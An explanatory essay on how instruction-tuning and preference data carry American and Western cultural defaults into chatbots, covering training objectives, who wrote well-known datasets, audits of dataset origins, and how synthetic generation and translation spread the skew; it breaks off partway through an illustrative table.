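# Cultural and geographic skew in the prompts and answers used for instruction tuning

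## Instruction tuning and the ways culture enters it

Instruction tuning is the stage of training at which a language model that already predicts text well learns to answer requests. Developers train it on prompts paired with reference answers, which it learns to reproduce. People or other models write these answers, and every answer reflects decisions about what makes a good reply, such as which units to use, whose holidays to assume, and how bluntly to disagree. In practice, most of the pairs come from a few places, mainly the United States and a handful of other Western countries, so most of these decisions do too. Models trained on the pairs tend to favor those places' conventions.

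### From base model to chatbot

Every chatbot starts as a base model, which developers train on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). This stage is called pretraining. A base model continues the text it is given, even when that text is a question that calls for an answer. The *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of the RLHF Book, an online textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, illustrates this with the question "What is the capital of France?" A base model might extend the pattern with "What is the capital of Germany?", while an instruction-tuned model replies that the capital is Paris.

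Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), needs little data. Lambert's chapter suggests that about a million prompts are enough for an excellent model, and soon after ChatGPT appeared, human-written sets of around ten thousand examples were the state of the art. A single team can write that many answers, so its habits can greatly influence the model.

Preference tuning usually follows. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and the chatbot is then trained to produce high-scoring answers while staying close to its original behaviour. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the chatbot's probabilities directly from the comparisons. Both usually rest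 on a formula, set out in *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)). Here r is an answer's score, and σ converts the difference to a value between 0 and 1. If both answers assume an American reader, that assumption adds about the same amount to each score and cancels out, so the comparison teaches the model almost nothing about it.

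In *What Broke & Why*, a handbook on post-training, Verma (2026) adds a third kind of training, in which a program such as a unit test checks the model's output. Verma sums up the three by saying that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste and this third kind teaches judgement. The third kind probably has the least to do with culture, since a unit test gives the same result everywhere.

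### What the SFT objective rewards

For a dataset D of prompts x and reference answers y, SFT adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise

L(θ) = − (average over all pairs in D of log π_θ(y | x))

where π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the answer, given the prompt. In words: make the reference answers as probable as possible. A model writes one token at a time, so the log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. The loss is the one that developers already use in pretraining, as the RLHF Book points out, except that they usually mask the prompt. The model learns from the answers and not from the questions.

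This formula does not distinguish the information stated in an answer from the assumptions behind it. Suppose a dataset has 100 prompts that ask how hot the oven should be for roast vegetables, none of which names a country, and 90 of the answers are in Fahrenheit. The loss is lowest when the model gives Fahrenheit a probability of 0.9. If the chatbot then always picks the most likely token, it answers in Fahrenheit every time, although only 90% of the answers in the data use it. No annotator wrote that readers are American, but the answers reflect that assumption, and the objective rewards the model for reproducing it just as it rewards correct cooking advice.

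The formula does not, however, show that a given habit came from instruction data. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, is typically ten to a hundred times smaller in instruction tuning than in pretraining. A base model pretrained on many American recipes may favour Fahrenheit before instruction tuning begins, and only experiments can determine how much each stage contributes.

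### Five carriers

Before chatbots became popular, *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues, 2022) named four dimensions along which cultures differ in ways that matter to language technology: linguistic form and style; common ground, meaning the knowledge people assume others share; "aboutness", meaning the topics people care to talk about; and values. For a training pair, a more convenient list is the five elements that carry culture: the task, the facts the answer treats as standard, the names and examples, the moral assumptions, and the variety of language.

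One story can serve as an example for all five. In an April 2026 opinion article in The Jakarta Post, Gareth Barkin, an anthropologist at the University of Puget Sound who has studied Indonesia for more than thirty years, described a friend in Indonesia who had asked ChatGPT, in Indonesian, how to handle a difficult family dispute. The reply, in perfect Indonesian, advised the friend to put their own preferences first, communicate directly and consider cutting off relatives who did not respect their boundaries. The anecdote is second-hand, there is no transcript, and nobody can say which training data, if any, shaped the reply. But the exchange can still serve as a hypothetical training pair, with that reply as the reference answer.

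Culture first enters through the choice of tasks. The people who build a dataset decide whether to include a prompt about a family quarrel and how to frame it. A prompt that treats the quarrel as a problem for one person to solve with a stranger's advice sets a different task from one that asks which uncle should mediate, and a dataset can easily hold hundreds of the first kind and none of the second. Hershcovich and colleagues give beer reviews as their example of a skewed task. Researchers have long used these reviews to test whether software can tell praise from complaint, but they mean little in a culture where nobody drinks beer.

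Culture also enters through the facts that an answer treats as standard. Advice to cut off a relative presupposes that the user can afford to live apart from the family and does not depend on it for work or childcare. A reference answer would rarely state these assumptions.

An answer of this type might well illustrate its point with a sister who criticises everyone at Thanksgiving, though Barkin's account mentions no names or examples. Each such detail is trivial, but together they determine what an ordinary sister, meal or wedding looks like in the model's answers, because the training objective counts the tokens of an illustration the same way as those of the advice. Hershcovich and colleagues mention a research dataset entirely about pizza. When other researchers later let native speakers choose the concepts for a set of images, the set included vada, an Indian food, and about a quarter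 of the non-Western concepts had no match in a standard English dictionary database.

Barkin's friend noticed the moral assumptions. The reply centred on individual autonomy, whereas Indonesian social life, on Barkin's account, tends to give more weight to consensus, social harmony and the family as a group. Neither emphasis makes advice wrong in itself. The problem is that the user had expressed no view and was given one side as common sense.

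The last carrier, the variety of language, seems to have been fine, since the grammar was flawless and the tone appropriate. That may well be why the problems with the other carriers were hard to see. But getting the language right takes more than grammar, because communities differ in how direct they like to be. Hershcovich and colleagues give the example of an offer of help phrased as an imperative, which is polite in Polish but rude in English. They also concede that style and values overlap, and "communicate directly" involves both.

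Of the ways culture enters English-language data, the choice of national variety is the easiest to count. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) compiled 1,813 matched pairs of American and British forms and searched for them in 21 public post-training datasets. They found nearly 29 million occurrences, 76% of them American. Every dataset favored American forms, from 65% in Dolly to 90% in a version of WizardLM, which is clear evidence of a consistent skew. The six pretraining corpora they examined also lean American, so the count doesn't show which stage of training is responsible for a chatbot's spelling. Nor does comparing American and British forms measure Indian or Nigerian usage that differs from both.

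### Not knowing, not defaulting, and favouring other values

When a chatbot gives an Indonesian user American advice, at least three different things could have gone wrong, and people often confuse them. The model may lack information about how Indonesian families tend to handle disputes. It may have that information, and produce it when asked the right question, but default to an American setting when the prompt names no country. Or it may have the information, and have been told where the user lives, but still rate the American answer as better.

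Naming the country in a question is a rough way to tell whether a model lacks a local fact or just doesn't use it by default. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "orange". When asked what colour pumpkins are in Japan, it correctly answered "green", so it had the fact but did not use it by default.

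They then measured how common this is, using questions with two options, such as which of two names is more likely "here". Each model answered the questions in English, with prompts that began "I live in" followed by a country's name, and in that country's language without the hint. The gap in accuracy usually exceeded 10 percentage points. It was 35 points for a small version of Google's Gemma 2 and 22 for a larger one, and 37 and 20 for small and large versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. It reached 68 points for Bengali on Aya, a model built to be multilingual.

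This comparison sets English against another language, so a model that simply reads Bengali badly would also show a gap. Veselovsky and colleagues partly addressed this problem with a further test. When they put a single local word in front of the question, such as the name of a dish or a currency, the gap shrank dramatically. Because one word can indicate the country but can't improve a model's Bengali, this result suggests that much of the gap came from the model's default assumptions about which country was meant.

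Barkin reports something similar for the Indonesian word *malu*, which dictionaries translate as "shame" but which anthropologists describe as a shared awareness of one's place among other people. When asked to define the word, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all mentioned its social side. But when given a scenario that used the word, all three treated *malu* as a private emotion. In one representative answer, the model suggested managing it through self-reflection and building confidence. This looks like a failure of default, but it could also be a preference for individualist psychology. Researchers could test this by naming the country and the tradition in the scenario and seeing whether the advice changed.

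A model that gets local facts right may still not agree with local values, so values need separate tests. *Location Not Found* (2026) presents a benchmark covering 49 locales that checks only whether models supply the right local facts, and it treats agreement with local values as a separate dimension. The remedies also differ. A model that lacks knowledge about a place needs more data about it, while a model that assumes the wrong place by default needs to ask or infer where the user is. If a model favours one culture's values, more data is not enough, because somebody has to decide what it should favour instead.

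Deference to local norms is not always the right choice. Hershcovich and colleagues describe a conflict between respecting each culture's values and protecting the people whom some of those values hurt, and they do not claim to resolve it. Someone with a violent father may need to be told to leave, whatever country they live in. Adapting also requires judging when users want it. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, point to evidence that users may want software to understand their dialect but not to reply in it. In Veselovsky and colleagues' experiments, naming the country made models' stories more alike and more stereotyped.

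### "Western", "WEIRD" and the country as a stand-in

"Western" is a loose word, as researchers mostly know. Much of the literature uses the more specific label WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), taken from *The Weirdest People in the World?* by Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010). They criticised psychology for drawing general conclusions from a narrow group of people. In the field's leading journals between 2003 and 2007, 96% of the people studied came from Western industrialised countries, which hold 12% of the world's population, and 68% came from the United States alone. The comparisons they gathered suggested that these people are often outliers, on matters from fairness to visual illusions, and so a poor basis for claims about everybody. They meant no moral judgement by the acronym.

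Henrich and colleagues use "Western" loosely. They define it in a note as north-western Europe plus societies of British descent, such as the United States and Australia, but the 96% figure includes all of Europe, as well as Israel. "Western" and "American" are not interchangeable either. Henrich and colleagues contrast Americans with other Westerners separately, and advice to cut off one's relatives might seem foreign to many people in Italy too.

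In *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) surveyed 90 papers on culture in language models and found that none explicitly defined culture and most used a region or a language to represent it. They call the usual contrast with a single dominant Western culture sociologically problematic, since the West contains as many different groups as anywhere else, but practically useful for showing that models represent other places poorly.

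Using country as a proxy for culture is partly laziness, but schools, media and laws do mostly stop at borders, and international surveys report their results by country. In *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) argue that the shortcut works only if people within a country resemble one another and people in different countries differ. They pooled 558 studies that had used a standard questionnaire on work-related values and found that about 80% of the variation lay within countries. For individualism, the value at issue in Barkin's story, the share was about 83%.

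An 80/20 split still leaves room for real national differences, since it implies that national averages typically spread about half as widely as individuals do within a country. If two countries' averages differ by half the spread within a country, and values follow a bell curve, about 31% of people in the less individualist country are more individualist than the average person in the other. A chatbot that gave everyone in a country the advice typical of that country would therefore give many people advice that doesn't fit their values.

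Borders can also be arbitrary. Taras and colleagues mention Nigeria, which Britain created in 1914 by merging two colonies for administrative convenience. Coarser groupings are worse. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises one benchmark for putting Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label, and another for treating Arabic as "Middle Eastern culture". *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) is milder, treating such proxies as incomplete but still informative.

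How much a user's country helps a chatbot depends on which part of the answer is cultural. Country is often the right unit for facts an answer treats as standard, such as currency, units or inheritance law, so a chatbot that knows the user is in Indonesia can get a lot right. It is a weak clue to how to handle a family quarrel. Some researchers studied the Jakarta region instead of the whole country because they doubted that Indonesia has one general culture to measure. Even people in the same area can disagree, and Barkin's friend might have disagreed with the neighbours about what to say to the family.

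## Who writes the prompts and reference answers

Country is a weak clue to both a user's views and a dataset's contents. The people who write reference answers often live far from the company that pays them, and they follow that company's instructions. Developers usually publish a dataset's size and languages but much less about where its writers live, so the few exceptions are valuable.

Most of the well-known public datasets appeared between 2021 and 2024. Their human contributors were paid contractors, researchers, employees, volunteers and ordinary chatbot users. Models now write most new reference answers, so these datasets partly reflect past practice, though developers still mix some of them into training data.

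### Paid contractors

The best documented case is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Of the roughly 13,000 training prompts used for supervised fine-tuning, 11,295 came from the contractors and 1,430 from customers trying out OpenAI's models. The contractors wrote the answers to both. OpenAI had picked most of those customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees' contacts. A language detector classified about 96% of the company's whole collection, including the data for preference tuning, as English. Ouyang and colleagues suspect the real share was 99% or higher.

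Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, while Albanians, Brazilians, Canadians, Colombians, Indians, Uruguayans and Zimbabweans made up 5% each. These percentages would fit 18 people answering the nationality question, with four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person of each other nationality. If so, only four of the 18, the three Americans and the Canadian, came from rich English-speaking countries.

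The survey sample is tiny, and about half the team did not respond. A count of people also doesn't show how many answers each person wrote, and nationality doesn't show where someone lived. Ouyang and colleagues say that the contractors mostly lived in the United States or Southeast Asia, which is hard to reconcile with four Bangladeshi respondents unless some had moved or the description was imprecise.

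Workers' backgrounds differed in other projects. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), 45% of the 21 people who answered a similar survey were American and 30% were Filipino. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), which describes DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, reports that every participant lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as a first language. Participants in these two projects mostly judged model outputs, so they influenced preference data more than reference answers. The samples are generally small. Of the five early projects that *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) compares, only two had demographic details for more than 28 people.

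OpenAI's researchers had a lot of influence over what the InstructGPT contractors wrote. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and OpenAI measured how often they agreed with its researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75%. Candidates also wrote sample answers to delicate prompts, and the researchers graded these answers from 1 to 7, with a soft cutoff of 6. Once the contractors were hired, the researchers wrote their instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues say that the model was aligned to the preferences of the researchers as well as those of the contractors, and they do not claim that either group was the right one.

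### Researchers who reused older datasets

Writing thousands of answers is expensive, and university and company researchers already had decades of datasets for tasks such as translation or judging whether a review is positive. For FLAN, Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google turned 62 public datasets into instructions, as described in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). They wrote ten templates for each dataset, such as a question asking whether a film review is positive or negative. The datasets were mostly in English, apart from translation tasks. The researchers worded the requests themselves but took the reference answers from the existing datasets.

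Up to three of the ten templates for each dataset reversed the task. For film reviews, a reversed template asked the model to write a review. The original review changed from the input to the reference answer, and the model learned to reproduce it word by word. People who had posted reviews years earlier thus unknowingly became authors of instruction data, which reflected their choice of films and way of praising them.

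*Super-NaturalInstructions* covered many more tasks and drew on more people. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) collected 1,616 tasks from 88 contributors. The tasks covered 55 languages, and 576 of the tasks were not in English. Some contributors had responded to a public call, and others were students at Arizona State University who contributed as part of a course. The paper lists authors at universities in India, Iran, the Netherlands and Singapore, among other places. One or two other experts reviewed each task, usually over four to six rounds, to check that an average speaker of the language could follow the instructions. Comments from paid crowdworkers then led to further improvements to the English instructions only, because Wang and colleagues found it hard to recruit good crowdworkers in other languages.

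### Employees and volunteers

In March and April 2023, more than 5,000 employees of Databricks, an American software company, wrote Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 prompts and answers in English. They used categories borrowed from InstructGPT, such as brainstorming and summarising. The company barred them from copying from the web (except Wikipedia) or using a chatbot. Databricks warns in Dolly's documentation that the content may reflect the make-up of its staff, some of whom were not native English speakers. Dolly had about 10 million monthly downloads, far more than any other collection in a table of 38 in *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023).

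OpenAssistant, a project started in 2022 by the German non-profit LAION, relied on volunteers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports 161,443 messages in 35 languages from more than 13,500 people. English and Spanish dominate. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the English to the project's origins in the English-speaking open-source community, and the Spanish to publicity from well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning. A later review, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), instead ranks German second, with 20% compared with 10% for Spanish. The organisers' account is probably right, since they had the data and could explain where the Spanish came from.

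The project was open to volunteers, but they were not a representative sample of the public. Of 270 people who answered a survey on the project's Discord server, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. A few people wrote much of the data. The organisers' guidelines asked for assistant replies that were "polite, helpful, concise, friendly, and safety-aware". Contributors earned points on a leaderboard when others ranked their replies highly. This was a sensible way to discourage spam, but it also rewarded contributors for writing the kind of answer that most other volunteers liked.

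### People who were only chatting

The last way to get prompts from people is to collect them from real conversations. ShareGPT was a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT, and developers scraped it for training data. Mahari and colleagues list a version with about 77,000 conversations. The users had no guidelines, and nobody systematically recorded where they lived.

WildChat is better documented. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, and several universities offered free access to OpenAI's models to people who agreed to have their chats collected. In 2024 they released about a million conversations in 68 languages. About a fifth of the users had American internet addresses, and Russian and Chinese addresses were the next most common.

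In both datasets, humans wrote only the prompts, and ChatGPT or closely related models wrote the reference answers. Because SFT usually trains a model only on the answers, the users' own habits enter mainly through the tasks they choose. The answers follow whatever rules OpenAI had trained into the model that wrote them, and a user who asks a question from Jakarta can still get advice suited to somebody in California.

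### What the mixtures contain

Developers rarely train on one of these datasets alone. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) ran language-identification software on the SFT data of several open models. The data for Tülu 2, a 2023 model from the Allen Institute for AI, combined FLAN, OpenAssistant, ShareGPT and other sources. It contained 51 languages but was 86.9% English. UltraChat, a dataset of about 1.5 million conversations generated by OpenAI's models, was 99.9% English.

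The developers of Tülu 2 meant to train on English data, but 13.1% of the samples were in other languages. Most of these came from ShareGPT (141,970), with another 16,801 from FLAN and 11,441 from OpenAssistant. Spanish made up 2.5% of the mixture and Indonesian 0.29%, while Ryan and colleagues found only 71 Bengali samples among about 1.3 million. UltraChat had three samples in Indonesian and none in Bengali.

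These counts also show how easily documentation goes wrong. Mahari and colleagues list ShareGPT as having only one language, yet Ryan and colleagues found more non-English samples in it than the total number of conversations Mahari and colleagues list. The two groups evidently used different copies or counted conversations differently. Even an accurate language count doesn't identify locale, since a Spanish answer might assume a reader in Mexico, Spain or Texas.

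The Allen Institute's next mixture, for Tülu 3 (November 2024), has 939,344 prompts, some of them from the older sources. About 90,000 come from FLAN, 100,000 from WildChat, with GPT-4's answers, and 7,132 from OpenAssistant. Another 9,500 come from No Robots, which was written by paid contractors, and 100,000 from Aya, a multilingual volunteer project. Models wrote roughly 285,000, about three in ten, using short descriptions of imaginary people to write for. The mixture also contains a good deal of other model-written material. The institute's later model, OLMo 3, uses instruction data derived from this mixture.

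Humans now write only a minority of open data. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* points out that using models to create or judge training data moves decisions from contributors to the model and whoever prompts it. For Tülu 3, a small team in Seattle chose the proportions of the data and most of the prompts given to the models.

### Counting the countries behind the data

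Individual datasets can be unusual, but researchers have tried to describe the whole field in three large audits. Mahari and colleagues published the first for the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers who trace where training data comes from. The second, from the same group, is *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* by Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024). The third is *AtlasNLP* by Nwatu, Amare and colleagues (August 2026). The audits cover different kinds of data and use "country" in different senses, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

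| Audit | What it covers | How it links data to countries |
|---|---|---|
| Mahari and colleagues | 1,858 fine-tuning datasets in 44 collections | By the languages that people in each country speak |
| Longpre and colleagues | 3,717 text datasets for post-training, plus speech and video | By the headquarters of the organisations that released each dataset |
| Nwatu and colleagues | 13,462 dataset records from research papers on language processing of all kinds | By the authors' institutions and, separately, by the people or places that the data represents |

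For the first audit, legal and AI experts traced each dataset back through papers, code repositories and websites to its original source. This is slow because developers often repackage each other's datasets and drop the documentation. Universities and other academic organisations helped create 69% of the datasets. The largest single contributors, all American, were the Allen Institute for AI (12.3%), the University of Washington (8.9%) and Facebook AI Research (8.4%).

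Mahari and colleagues then scored how well the datasets covered each country's languages. A country k gets

S_k = Σ_l (p_kl × N_l)

where p_kl is the share of its people who speak language l, and N_l is the number of datasets that contain that language. Suppose that 1,000 datasets contain English and 10 contain Hausa. A country where half the people speak English and 30% speak Hausa scores 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 10 = 503, and 500 of those points come from English. The score is therefore generous to countries such as Nigeria, because it credits them with English text from anywhere. Even so, Asian, African and South American countries came out poorly. Mahari and colleagues add that where such countries do seem to have coverage, the text and dialect nearly always come from North American or European creators and websites, though they admit this is hard to measure precisely.

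In the second audit, which contains the most quoted figures, Longpre and colleagues doubled the number of text datasets by adding recent and popular ones up to 2024. They assigned each creator organisation to the country of its headquarters, except for a few that they classed as international. For text, the creators' countries had a Gini coefficient of 0.92.

The Gini coefficient, which economists mostly use for income, measures how unequally something is divided. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one party has nearly everything. It equals the sum of the absolute differences between every two countries, counting each pair in both directions, divided by twice the average times the square of the number of countries. If five countries make 100 datasets between them and each makes 20, the coefficient is 0. If one makes 80 and the others make 5 each, the differences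 add up to 600, the divisor is 2 × 20 × 25 = 1,000, and the coefficient is 0.6. A value of 0.92 would result if 8 countries out of 100 made equal amounts and the other 92 made nothing.

That is very concentrated, more so than for speech (0.86) or video (0.74). The number of contributing countries has risen every year, but the coefficient has not changed significantly since 2013, because the leading countries kept adding data too.

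Longpre and colleagues also give shares by continent, which the Gini coefficient of 0.92 does not show. Organisations in North America and Europe account for 93% of text tokens, and those in Africa and South America for less than 0.2%. Counting tokens gives a lot of weight to a few very large collections. In the first audit's table, one collection, xP3x, holds about 95% of all the examples and covers 245 languages. The second audit extends the first, so a few such collections probably have a big influence on the 93%. The figure is good evidence about who publishes the data but much weaker evidence about what a typical developer trains on, since hardly anybody uses all of it.

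AtlasNLP has a broader scope, and most of the datasets it covers were never meant for instruction tuning. Nwatu and colleagues used language models to search the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research, for papers that introduce datasets, and to extract the countries involved, with human checks. These datasets are still relevant because FLAN and Super-NaturalInstructions were built from similar ones, but AtlasNLP can't show what is in a chatbot's training mixture.

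Only 18.2% of the records named the country that the data represented. In those records, the United States, China, India, the United Kingdom and Germany made up 36.4% of all country mentions, and 39 of 197 countries were not mentioned. Of the possible combinations of a country and a task, such as question answering for Ghana, 79% had no dataset.

In AtlasNLP, American institutions accounted for 21.3% of the links between the countries that made datasets and the countries represented in them. This is largely compatible with the 93% for North America and Europe together, because it covers only one country and AtlasNLP counts every dataset equally, whatever its size. The calculation also leaves out most English datasets, because their authors rarely named a country, and American data is probably common among those.

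### From the creator to the content

The data may well be American, but that doesn't follow from American organisations having made most of it. For example, Ouyang and colleagues list 36 languages other than English in the InstructGPT data, including Esperanto and Tibetan but not Filipino or Bengali, even though the contractors' nationalities would lead one to expect a good deal of the Philippines and Bangladesh in it.

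The contractors' instructions help to explain this. OpenAI asked them to work out what the person who wrote each prompt wanted, and that person was usually writing in English to a company in San Francisco. A contractor in Dhaka who cooks in Celsius might reasonably guess that the customer asking about roast vegetables is American, and answer in Fahrenheit. She also knows that OpenAI's researchers decide which answers are good. Her answer would then reflect an American assumption rather than her own habits.

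Guidelines can also counter the skew. For the final evaluation of InstructGPT, OpenAI told the contractors that "football" should not mean American football and that "the president" need not be the American one. So at least some people at the company had noticed the problem by early 2022. But these instructions were for judging finished models, and the contractors may not have had similar advice when they wrote the training answers.

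Some evidence suggests that the choice of contractors mattered little. OpenAI hired a second group from the same vendors, without the screening test, and they preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. OpenAI also split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four of them at a time. The models predicted the preferences of the excluded group with 69.6% accuracy, slightly below the 72.4% for the groups used in training. But neither test compared nationalities, and all the contractors worked for OpenAI. A Filipino team working for a Filipino client might have written quite different answers.

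An organisation's headquarters is no better a guide. Longpre and colleagues deliberately assign a dataset to whoever released it for machine learning, not to the people who wrote the underlying text. FLAN's film reviews would count as coming from the organisation that compiled them, wherever the reviewers lived. AtlasNLP records producers and represented countries separately, so the two can be compared more directly. Only 27% of the links involving American institutions were to data about the United States, whereas 62% of those involving Chinese institutions were to data about China. Nigerian institutions had helped make just 22% of the datasets about Nigeria, and Egyptian institutions 11% of those about Egypt.

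The American figure of 27% is probably too low, because researchers are more likely to name the country they study when readers would not assume it. The title of a dataset of Nigerian tweets includes "Nigeria", for example, while the title of one of American tweets often includes only "English". But the figure does show that a dataset from Michigan can be about Ethiopia, though its questions may still reflect what people in Michigan wanted to know.

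Looking at the text itself is more reliable, and the one easy measure is spelling and vocabulary. In Nayeem and Rafiei's count, Dolly leaned least towards American forms, even though employees of an American company wrote it. The dataset that leaned most, a version of WizardLM, consists of model-generated text. It is unclear why Dolly scored so low, but Databricks has staff in many countries, and the Wikipedia passages that employees pasted into their prompts may have contributed some of the British forms.

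## How translation and model-generated data spread the skew

A model wrote the most American dataset in Nayeem and Rafiei's count. The model could pick up this skew because people chose the examples it imitated and other people wrote the text it learned from. Developers can translate such a dataset into dozens of languages for about $10,000, and its assumptions tend to survive translation.

### How 175 tasks became 52,000

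*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known method for generating instruction data with a model. The researchers and their labmates at the University of Washington first wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and a worked example. They then used GPT-3, a base model, to generate the data.

1. A program picks eight instructions at random, six of them human-written and two that the model wrote earlier, and puts them in a numbered list of tasks. GPT-3 continues the list with new instructions.
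2. GPT-3 marks each new instruction as a classification task or not. Classification tasks have a small set of possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative".
3. GPT-3 writes an example of each task, with a reference answer, after reading worked examples from the seed tasks. For classification tasks it writes the answer first and then a matching input, because otherwise too many inputs fitted the same answer.
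4. A filter deletes faulty and repetitive items. The surviving instructions join the pool for the next round.

This produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples, which Wang and colleagues then used to train GPT-3 itself. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 200 and judged that 92% of the instructions described a valid task but only 58% of the answers were correct.

The seed writers' assumptions enter at steps 1 and 3. In step 1, GPT-3's prompt always includes six requests that people in one American laboratory thought worth making. In step 3, it also includes the answers they wrote. The examples for open-ended tasks include converting 85°F to Celsius, and those for classification include deciding whether a speaker is a Democrat or a Republican and checking claims about the US housing market. Not all the examples are American, as one passage is about a British spy novel set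 in Jamaica. Wang and colleagues used the same examples throughout step 3, so the Fahrenheit conversion was in the prompt for each of about 41,000 instructions. That may not have mattered much, since it was one of six examples and has little bearing on a task such as writing a recipe.

The assumptions built into GPT-3 probably matter more, because the model generates the topic and details of each new task. Wang and colleagues expect the method to favour tasks common in pretraining text, and they worry that repeated rounds could amplify stereotypes. The six human-written instructions in every prompt should limit this drift, but they also mean that every round draws on the work of the same laboratory.

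### What filtering can remove

The main filter rejects a new instruction if it is too similar to any existing one. It uses ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, which in its simplest form is

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

where m and n are the lengths of the two instructions in words and L is the length of the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order. Wang and colleagues accepted only instructions that scored below 0.7 against everything already in the pool.

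Suppose the pool contains "Plan a Thanksgiving dinner for six people" and GPT-3 then writes "Plan a Diwali dinner for six people". The two instructions share six of their seven words, so the score is 12/14, or about 0.86, and the filter rejects the Diwali instruction. "Suggest side dishes to go with a Thanksgiving turkey" shares only two words with the first instruction and scores 4/16, or 0.25, so the filter keeps it. A filter meant to increase variety can therefore keep many differently worded Thanksgiving requests while rejecting the same request about another holiday.

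The other rules catch instructions that are too long or too short, answers that repeat the input, and requests that mention images. None of them checks which country an answer assumes. A developer could add a rule to limit mentions of American places, but deleting examples wouldn't add the ones about Diwali dinners that GPT-3 never wrote. Quality checks can also introduce assumptions. *UPDESH* (2025), which introduces 9.5 million synthetic examples in 13 Indic languages, warns that data pipelines often embed ideas of quality taken from English, and that the standard checks for fluency, correctness and diversity are often insufficient.

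### Alpaca and the switch to a tuned teacher

A few months later, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford (2023) reused the 175 seed tasks with a different generator to build *Alpaca*. They had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write 52,000 instructions and answers, for less than $500, and trained Meta's LLaMA 7B on them. In a blind comparison, five student authors preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

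The switch to text-davinci-003 matters because that model had already been through post-training. Wang and colleagues describe it as a version of InstructGPT, so decisions by OpenAI's researchers and contractors could have reached Alpaca through the teacher model's answers. Taori and colleagues found that the teacher's short answers carried over to Alpaca, but they did not test for cultural assumptions. The idea that OpenAI's guidelines gave Alpaca a cultural default is therefore only a plausible inference. Separate experiments are needed to establish whether training on Alpaca shifts a model's stances or whether distillation transfers values.

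Developers have good reason to accept this risk. When Wang and colleagues had text-davinci-003 rewrite the answers in their own dataset, the model they trained on the new version did 10% better in human evaluation. But if every developer uses the strongest available model to write answers, many datasets will share that model's tendencies.

### Translating the prompts, the answers or both

Researchers soon translated Alpaca into other languages. *EuroAlpaca* (2026) describes two of the resulting datasets. For Okapi, researchers had ChatGPT translate Alpaca into 26 languages. For the other, researchers translated Dolly and a version of Alpaca with GPT-4's answers into 132 languages using Google's translation service.

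For *Bactrian-X*, Li, Koto and colleagues (2023) translated only the prompts from Alpaca and Dolly into 51 languages, then had ChatGPT write a new answer to each translated prompt. With the English originals, this came to 3.4 million pairs, about 67,000 per language. Translating the prompts cost around $10,000 and generating the answers only $3,000. They chose this method to save money and to avoid both "translationese", the stilted style of overly literal translation, and answers in a style foreign to the language.

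When a teacher model writes new answers to translated prompts, it can adapt them to the local culture, but the prompts still determine the topics. A question about Thanksgiving is still about Thanksgiving after it is translated into Burmese. The new answers also reflect the teacher's own cultural defaults, and Veselovsky and colleagues' pumpkin example suggests that writing in the local language is often not enough to change them.

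Li and colleagues' two quality checks would have missed this problem because neither covered whether an answer suited the country where people would read it. In the first, they translated 100 prompts per language back into English and compared them with the originals, a test that an American question passes easily. In the second, native speakers of six languages rated the answers for fluency and informativeness. They rated over 80% of answers satisfactory in Arabic, Indonesian and Chinese, but found many poor ones in Tamil and Burmese.

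### One pair in translation

In an invented training pair, the prompt asks for a plan for Emily, who is 20 and hosting Thanksgiving for the first time. The reference answer tells her to roast a 12-pound turkey at 325°F, to have an older relative buy the wine because she is not yet 21, and to tell her aunt directly if the aunt's criticism hurts her.

| Part of the pair | After literal translation into Spanish | What an editor in Mexico might write |
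|---|---|---|
| Words | Spanish | Spanish with Mexican usage |
| Name | Emily | Sofía |
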